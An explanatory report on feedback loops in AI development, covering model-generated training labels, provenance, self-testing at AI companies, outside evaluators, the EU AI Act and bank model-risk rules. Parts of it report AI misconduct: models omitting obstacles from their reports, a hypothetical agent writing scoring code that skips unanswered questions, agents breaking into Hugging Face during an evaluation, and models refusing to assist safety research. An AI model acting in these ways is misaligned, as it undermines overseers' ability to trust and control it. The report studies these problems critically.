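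The researchers also proved, for a simple statistical model, that such retraining eventually moves the model's estimate to the checker's. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 9 and the checker's is 12. The checker rejects data too far from 12, so each round pulls the model's estimate upwards. The estimate improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it rises to 12, where it is further from the truth than when it started. A stricter checker changes how fast this happens, but not the final estimate. An organisation that stops measuring against ground truth after the first good rounds would not notice when the model starts getting worse.

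### Would a large model decline as well?

Song and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and larger size did not clearly protect a model from losing ability. Code Llama, the largest, kept more of its ability than most. Qwen2.5-Coder started with the highest scores and lost the most.

The experiment was harsher than real training in some ways. Each round's 5,000 programs replaced the previous ones, an arrangement that did badly in earlier research on model collapse. Large developers keep their human-written code and use stronger filters than a compiler. In one test, the researchers replaced 5% of the retraining data with fresh, verified code, but the model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without the fresh code. This result is discouraging, though 5% is a small amount and the test was again a single run.

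The study also did not retrain a comparison model in the same way on human-written code. Retraining on any narrow set of 5,000 programs might make a model worse at other tasks. Without a filter, SantaCoder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round, then only to 7.3% over the next four. We would expect this pattern if the retraining itself caused much of the decline.

The size of the decline is therefore weak evidence about current large models, and their progress with verifiable rewards shows that models can improve by learning from their own output. But the argument about constant scores applies to models of any size. A large model that can't tell its good work from its bad gains nothing by selecting from it, and many tasks have no known answers to check against.

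### A limit on how far a bias can grow

Developers who can't avoid model-made labels can still benefit from knowing how much harm the labels can do. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) derives an upper limit on how large the resulting biases can get, such as labelling too many women as nurses.

Their example uses pictures of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the more likely answer will label all of them nurses. If its labels make up half of the data, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. The network in the faces experiment exaggerated "sad" for the same reason. A model that instead answers "nurse" for a random two thirds of the pictures would keep the share at 67%, but more of its labels would be wrong.

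In their general model, m new labels from people and k new labels from the current AI join the data in each round. The developer then trains a new AI on everything collected so far. The bias can never exceed:

(m + k) / m × δ

Here δ is the largest gap that a single training run can create between the bias in the training data and the bias in the resulting model's answers. With 1,000 human labels, 4,000 model labels and a δ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 5,000 / 1,000 × 2 = 10 points.

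This happens because four fifths of the new labels come from the model and carry its bias, while the human labels carry none. If the model's long-run bias is b, the data have a bias of 0.8b, and training adds up to 2 points. The bias stops growing when b = 0.8b + 2, which gives b = 10. If half of the labels came from people, the limit would be 4 points. With 100 human labels in every 5,000, it would be 100 points, which is too high to constrain the bias in practice.

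The formula makes strong assumptions about each of its terms:

- **m** counts labels from people whom the AI has not influenced and whose judgement doesn't change over time. The labels that the insurer's employees approve unread belong in k. Even the ones they read may not belong in m, because they saw the suggestion first.
- **k** counts labels taken directly from the latest model, in a constant proportion to m. In reality the proportion is rising, and people choose which AI output to publish.
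- **δ** must hold for any mix of labels the data might come to contain, and must not grow as the data set does. A developer can only estimate it, for example from the first model.

The limit also applies only to the average over many runs, and it assumes that the kinds of items that people and models label, such as photographs, stay the same.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the formula with 80% of new labels coming from the model. From a collection of photographs of everyday activities, they selected the activities in which most of the people shown (70%) were women. The first model answered "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the model answered "female" 97% of the time.

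In a test with pictures of animals and vehicles, δ was small, and the model's tendency to label too many pictures as dogs grew by only 0.8 points. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the same period because it had more data, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen steady progress.

In the third test, a language model generated text. When it searched for the most probable continuation of a sentence, the number of quotation marks in its output grew faster than the formula allows. The problem nearly disappeared when it drew words at random according to their probabilities. This may be a reason to distrust the likelihood filter in the code experiment, because keeping the most predictable quarter also favours whatever the model already produces most.

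### Keeping track of where data came from

Applying the formula requires knowing which labels came from people. For code on the internet, this is often impossible to find out afterwards. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. By October 2025, they had found 850,157 saved changes linked to Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 3.3% came from an account labelled as the agent's, the sign that most such studies rely on. The researchers found most of the others through notes in the descriptions of the changes. Some tools leave neither sign, and their code appears under the programmer's name.

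Missing records of origin, or provenance, also cause problems after training. A chatbot may summarise a report, a person may quote the summary, and someone may paste the quotation into a new conversation. The model then receives one observation as three reports. Allan Brooks similarly relied on fifty reassurances that all came from a single conversation.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two small language models. The models read reports about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a package was authentic, and estimated the probability of "yes". Each report was identified as either a new measurement or a copy of an earlier one. A copy adds no evidence, so it should not change the estimate.

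The researchers first trained the models on examples with the correct probabilities. Eight copies of the same evidence still shifted the models' estimates, on average by the equivalent of moving from 50% to about 75% or 25%. Each copy quoted the model's own previous estimate, so the model was partly reacting to its own output. When two reports differed only in whether they were labeled as a new measurement or a copy, the models responded to the difference less than a tenth as strongly as they should have.

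Huang and colleagues then added a training goal that penalised the models for changing their estimates when they read a copy, and for reacting too much or too little to new evidence. After this training, the same eight copies raised the models' estimates from 50% to 52% or 53%. The models had not simply learned to ignore new reports, because they responded to the difference between a copy and a new measurement about 77% as strongly as they should. In a simulated feedback loop, where simulated people repeated a model's reports more often when it was more confident, the extra training reduced the errors by 65% to 91%. Both models have only about 4 billion parameters.

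The experiment also gave the models a complete and correct record of which report came from where. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to create that record, which is easiest when the data are new. With each label, the insurer could store who chose it and whether that person had already seen the AI's suggestion.

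## AI companies that use their models to build and test the next ones

The companies that develop the most capable AI models use current models to write code for their successors, help build the tests those successors have to pass, and monitor other AI agents for misbehaviour. A flaw in one model can therefore affect both the next model and the tests that should reveal the flaw.

### What the models do inside the company

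By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software, according to an Anthropic essay cited in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). The company still depended on people to choose which research problems mattered. At OpenAI, earlier models supervised the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on a software company's blog.

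This work seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the effect at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

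Models also help test themselves. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and its test results, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could influence the measurement of its own abilities in this way.

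This can go wrong even if the model isn't misaligned. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the model really solves 70. Because of bugs, the software marks five of its successes as failures and five of its failures as successes, so the reported score is 70. Staff notice the surprising failures and ask the model to investigate, and it correctly fixes the bugs that caused them. Nobody looks into the five surprising successes, and the score rises to 75.

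The companies also use models as supervisors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own descriptions of how they do this. At OpenAI, a model reads about 99.9% of the traffic from internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and its reviews arrive about 30 minutes later. This system produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months. At Anthropic, models filter and summarise the agents' sessions, and people read about 30 summaries a week. People also review code, with help from an AI reviewer, before it enters Anthropic's shared software, but they review research code less consistently.

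### How agents' code becomes the standard for judging agents' code

Carlucci and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, among others, then asked what could go wrong even with these controls in place. They had no inside access, so they modelled a generic AI company from public documents. They applied three methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen without any single part having failed:

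- **Looking for gaps in the plan.** The researchers compared the companies' published safety policies with what a complete system of control would need. The policies mention the power to pause or restrict a model, for example, but name nobody who holds it. They do name someone who can approve a model's temporary internal use before an audit is finished.
- **Looking for instructions that fail.** One example is an order to shut down an agent that comes after the agent has already done the damage, because the warning sat in a queue or the decision took too long.
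- **Looking at ordinary variation.** The researchers asked what happens when several parts of the system are all at the lax end of normal on the same day, or drift that way over months.

The third method produced two findings about self-validation. The first is that human reviewers who read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code tend to check whether the code does what the explanation describes. Suppose an agent writes that it removed a redundant safety check to make a program faster. The reviewer can easily confirm that the check is gone and the program is faster without asking whether the check was redundant. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The labelling experiment with health conversations supports their argument, since people moved towards GPT-4's tags even though they were paying attention.

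The reviewer is worse off if the explanation leaves things out. OpenAI found that its two GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The researchers call the other finding codebase saturation, a feedback loop that takes months. An agent writes code, a developer submits it, and the company merges it into the codebase, its shared collection of software. The next agent reads that codebase to learn how things are done. Over time, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that people use to tell normal code from faulty code.

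Suppose an AI agent habitually leaves unanswered questions out when it scores a model on a benchmark, which raises the model's score. The agent writes a scoring program that does this and an automatic test that expects the result. A year later, somebody writes a program that correctly counts unanswered questions as wrong. The new program fails the automatic test, so it appears to have a bug.

A growing workload makes both problems worse. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer who produced a few hundred lines of code a week before adopting coding agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 afterward. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing that much code would take 33 to 67 hours a week. The paper also cites another programmer whose team had a backlog because agents produced code faster than people could review it.

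Carlucci and colleagues didn't confirm that either pattern occurs at a real company, which would take operational data that only the developers have. They also acknowledge that other analysts could have found different hazards in the same documents. Some of the candidate patterns came from language models, which may have skewed the selection. Their third method assumes that everyone involved, including the agent, is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its controls.

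In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### Can a model tell good safety research from bad?

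If AI speeds up its own development, safety research has to keep up, and companies hope that AI can do much of this research too. Somebody then has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make that decision as experienced researchers would.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points and the scorers felt strongly confident. A model reads both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

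The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. They based this estimate on the two researchers who had discussed the same proposals separately, so neither had influenced the other.

With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be guessing or it could be right on nearly 70% of pairs. Most of the other models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing too, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tests. The advances that made recent models better at programming and mathematics have not obviously helped them here. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight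 to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds. The 77% also applies only to proposals on which people had clear opinions. Before the discussions, and with unclear cases included, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that a judgment is correct. When people carried out the research ideas in the study that Ding and colleagues describe, the experts' earlier ratings predicted the results poorly.

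AI agents do much better when somebody has already defined success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study in which Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Nine agents scored nearly perfectly on small models and far outperformed people working on the same problem, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026).

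The two results are compatible. An agent that can measure how well a method works doesn't need good judgement about research ideas, because it can try many and keep the ones that work. Such an agent is like Park and Choi's website agent when sign-up counts determined which changes to keep. An agent choosing between proposals can only judge them by their text, like the judge in the same experiment.

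But a good measurement in one setting may not apply in another. Gentic.news also reports that the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a Claude model it offers to customers.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for giving agents, even ones that nobody fully trusts, as many problems as possible where a checkable number measures progress. This would give people more time to decide which numbers are worth improving. That division of work makes sense as long as people, or tests that the agents didn't write, still do the measuring.

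### What outside reviewers found

A company that tests its own model also decides how to count the results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, of 4.2%. About two hours later, the figure was 2%. Fortune reporters found the change by comparing archived copies of the page (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Together, the changes lowered the new model's rate from about a third of the old model's to about a fifth.

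OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to represent "our best estimate of available model performance", which may well be true. But a reader of the page could not have known that the numbers had changed, let alone judged which were right.

METR has looked more closely at how a company reaches its conclusions. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was beyond that level. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

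Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what lay behind that result:

- Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the other 11.
- Four of the five then gave the lower answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this person as a "no".
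- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's introduction told employees that the company would use it to help rule the danger in or out, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Following up with only the five has the same effect as fixing only the bugs that lower a score. Some of the 11 may also have misunderstood the question, in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

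METR also doubted that employees can judge how much a model helps them. In its own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have convinced METR. METR pointed out the missing answer and then expected Anthropic to correct the report.

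METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another Anthropic report, about the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but found a few minor cases of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It suspected that there were others, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

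In both reviews, METR's agreement was based partly on evidence available only after the release, so METR could not have given the same assurance to a company deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar limit in its own testing. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The note also clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training the model, which matters because a model can pass a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

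Outsiders can also test a company's controls by attacking them. METR (2026) did this to Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of these weaknesses, and none seriously undermined the main claims in its sabotage report.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, gets access to some models before their release. It builds its own tests, so it relies less than a reviewer does on what a company chooses to write down.

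In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Such sabotage is the most important danger when a model helps build its successor. They found no confirmed case of it, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. A company that uses such a model may get less safety research done, even though the model isn't secretly undermining the work.

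On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from its hardest cybersecurity test, in which a model must take over the simulated network of a fictional company. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the test took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and the institute noted that it had not used the test before.

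Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Because of a setup error, both models started further inside the network than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, and nobody was defending the network. The result therefore shows what the models can do inside the network but doesn't show whether they could have got in.

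The institute disclosed the error itself and plans to test both starting positions. Independent testers also make mistakes, but they have less reason than the developer to leave a mistake uncorrected when it produces a convenient result.

In this case, the outside test supported OpenAI's earlier rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. But the institute published its results about two weeks after that model's release and three months after GPT-6 Astra's, so the public could use both models before seeing the results.

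### Who pays, and who may publish

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It has not taken money from AI companies, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute. Neither organisation therefore depends on the companies for income, but both depend on them for access to unreleased models. METR also needs access to the companies' internal documents and staff.

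In early 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and asked whether the agents could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the study without the public finding out. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided comparing the companies with one another. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its relationship with the companies influenced what it published without their having to order it to leave anything out.

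The terms for METR's work have changed over the year:

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report on automated research | Non-public documents and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact the review or block it, and did neither |
| Study of agents at four companies, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and other non-public information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but could not block the report |
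| Investigation of the July incident at OpenAI | Three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days | OpenAI could redact, and METR noted any redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of AI-led research at Anthropic, published in November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR itself wants more than a few days for such work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has called for independent investigators to trace an incident back to the training that caused it, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

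The November assessment shows how useful outside access can be and how little of what it reveals may reach the public. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when METR's data on unreleased models are included, so no outsider without access could have established it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share only its broadest conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

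On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that applies its own threshold has an incentive to conclude that its models haven't crossed it, because crossing it can mean more work or delay. Anthropic still let METR publish the disagreement.

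### The companies' case for testing their own models

Companies have good reasons to do most of their testing themselves, most obviously speed. METR began its review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. A company's own staff can test a model while it is still in training and change it the same day.

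METR responded by making its study of the four companies independent of any particular release. It examined each company's most capable internal models during one month, along with how the company used and monitored AI, and hopes to repeat this regularly. This approach is suited to finding slow problems such as codebase saturation, which wouldn't show up in a test of a single model, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide this week whether to release a model.

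Another reason is secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing a finding about how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same, and so increase the risk that METR was studying. Publishing details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures, such as how many code changes each reviewer has to handle, and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

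That would protect the secrets, but the public would have to trust the auditor's judgement instead of the company's. This is still an improvement if the auditor has less to gain from a favourable answer, which is another reason it matters who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it.

The companies also have expertise that outsiders lack. METR said it didn't have the knowledge of biological weapons or cybersecurity to examine one of Anthropic's central assumptions, that AI would automate AI research before it automated those fields. Few people outside the companies know how to get the best performance out of a new model, and a tester who doesn't may underestimate it. But judging by Anthropic's report, METR knew more about surveys than the company did, and the survey flaws METR found had nothing to do with AI.

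In October 2026, Anthropic tried to combine inside knowledge with outside judgement by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions for things like customer data and certain details of how a model is built. Much of what Anthropic removed from the November assessment doesn't obviously fit those categories, but it is unclear whether the new terms applied to that assessment.

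By working in the same office, METR's staff will see more of what goes on, but they may also come to share the assumptions of the colleagues they spend time with.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. OpenAI has also promised to bring in outside evaluators.

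Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking regulators' practice of permanently stationing inspectors inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose its inspectors and invited them in, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or refuse them entry.

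## Laws and rules that say who must do the checking

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A law can make outside checks compulsory and take the choice of checker away from the company. The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops and automation bias, but leaves most developers to assess themselves. Since 2011, American bank supervisors have pressed banks to have their models reviewed by people who didn't build them. Congress has passed no law for the most capable AI models, and much of the argument there is about who should evaluate them.

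### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most software for screening job applicants. Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks applicants. The tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices and treats every interview invitation as a sign of a good applicant.

One employer receives 1,000 applications from equally qualified people, half of whom have taken a career break. The tool ranks people with unbroken careers slightly higher, so its top 100 contains 60 people without a break and 40 with one. The recruiters read only those 100 applications and treat both groups equally, inviting one in five from each. They invite 12 people without a break and 8 with one. The records therefore show that 2.4% of all applicants without a break were invited, compared with 1.6% of those with one, which could lead the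 next version of the tool to rank people with career breaks even lower. The tool also appears to have missed nobody, since everyone the recruiters invited was in its top 100.

Article 15(4) of the Act covers this situation. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Act doesn't prescribe a method. In this example, the company could count invitations only among the applicants whom recruiters saw, which gives 12 of 60 and 8 of 40, or 20% for both groups. That correction fails if recruiters also favour people near the top of the list. Having recruiters judge some randomly chosen applicants without seeing the ranking would be safer.

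Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a hiring tool to design it so that the recruiters overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since the people in the dot experiments misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. A recruiter who understands the bias can still follow the tool too often.

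The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera to a list of wanted people. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the rule is considered disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the main uses of the technology.

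Both people may still follow the software if they see its suggested match. A blind check would show each of them several similar faces without revealing which one the software had picked.

### Who verifies that the developer complied

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a company that sells a hiring tool does its own assessment of the tool. It compares its documents and procedures with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and puts the CE mark on it.

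Developers of biometric systems can do the same only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to make such assessments. The developer usually chooses the notified body and pays it.

| Duty for the hiring tool | Who has the duty | Who checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Limit feedback loops (Article 15) | Software company | Software company |
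| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Software company | Software company |
| Assign competent people to oversee the tool (Article 26) | Employer | Employer |
| Plan how to monitor the tool after sale (Article 72) | Software company | Software company |

A developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes it planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A company that declares in advance that its tool will learn from recruiters' choices may therefore need to assess it only once, before any feedback has occurred.

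That makes monitoring after the sale especially important. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data from employers or other sources on how the tool performs throughout its lifetime. If the company uses the recruiters' invitations as its measure of performance, the monitoring will repeat the error in the training data. National authorities can demand the company's documents and order it to fix or withdraw the tool, but they can't examine every tool on the market.

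None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for high-risk uses such as employment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI inside products that have their own safety laws, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that lawmakers separated these amendments from a larger package so that they would take effect before the original deadline.

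Even after December 2027, a tool that was already on sale will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious that learning from recruiters counts as a change in design.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also give developers a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers need this data because they can't test whether a tool disadvantages a group without knowing who belongs to it.

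Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must now mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. This duty is relevant to model collapse because reliable marks would help developers find AI output in their training data, though people can remove some marks.

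### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on such models. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7.

The guidance's central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. This takes independence, competence and influence. A reviewer who reports to the head of the team that built the model has a reason to be lenient. An outsider who doesn't understand the mathematics will miss errors, and a junior analyst may find them and be overruled. The guidance recommended that reviewers generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether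 it passes.

SR 11-7 also asked banks to compare forecasts with outcomes, using data from a period that the developers hadn't used to build the model. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default within a year and 5% do, the forecast was wrong even if reviewers approved the model. Insurers can't check stored complaint labels this way, because no later outcome shows whether the customer was complaining.

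If a bank's model wrongly rejects people with irregular incomes, none of them will get a loan and repay it, so the model can look excellent when its predictions are compared with actual repayments. The bank could find the error by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

### Did independent validation work?

There is little public evidence about how well banks' reviewers do their work. An official report may describe a reviewer's failure to stop a bad model, but nobody sees the losses that reviewers prevent.

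The best-known failure is from JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring how much one of its investment units could lose in a day. They had noticed that staff copied data between spreadsheets by hand to run the model, and that this invited errors. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the investments look about half as volatile as they were. The unit later lost about $6 billion. The model wasn't the main cause, but it helped the unit stay within its risk limits by making its risk look much smaller.

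The bank's own investigation found that the unit had pressed for a quick approval, and that this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the problems. The reviewers were competent enough to spot the weakness but lacked the influence to hold up the model until someone fixed it.

A larger body of evidence comes from Germany, where banks can use their own models, with the supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital they need. The fewer defaults a model predicts, the less capital the bank needs. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was greater.

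The German study shows that approved models can remain wrong in the bank's favor, and that comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal the error. It doesn't test SR 11-7, and it can't show how much worse the models would have been without any review.

### The 2026 revision leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the comparison of model outputs with outcomes. It also says banks should consider the risk that models relying on the same data or assumptions will fail together, a problem that AI judges share.

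In other ways, the guidance is less demanding of banks. Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the OCC had set no such threshold in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The rigour of a review also matters more under the guidance than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

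A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before anyone has validated it if the bank takes extra care, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This is sensible in a real emergency, but JPMorgan's investment unit also thought its model was urgent.

The guidance doesn't cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text or images, because both are new and changing quickly. It does cover other kinds of AI, so it applies to a traditional model that scores loan applications but not to a language model that summarises the same applications for a loan officer.

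Banks' general duties still require them to manage the risks of generative AI. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations and mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. Supervisors also plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, so they may add firmer guidance later.

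Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked bank supervisors to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, and warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

### Who would evaluate the most capable models?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also uses bank supervision as a model. He proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to slow the whole industry. The evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*.

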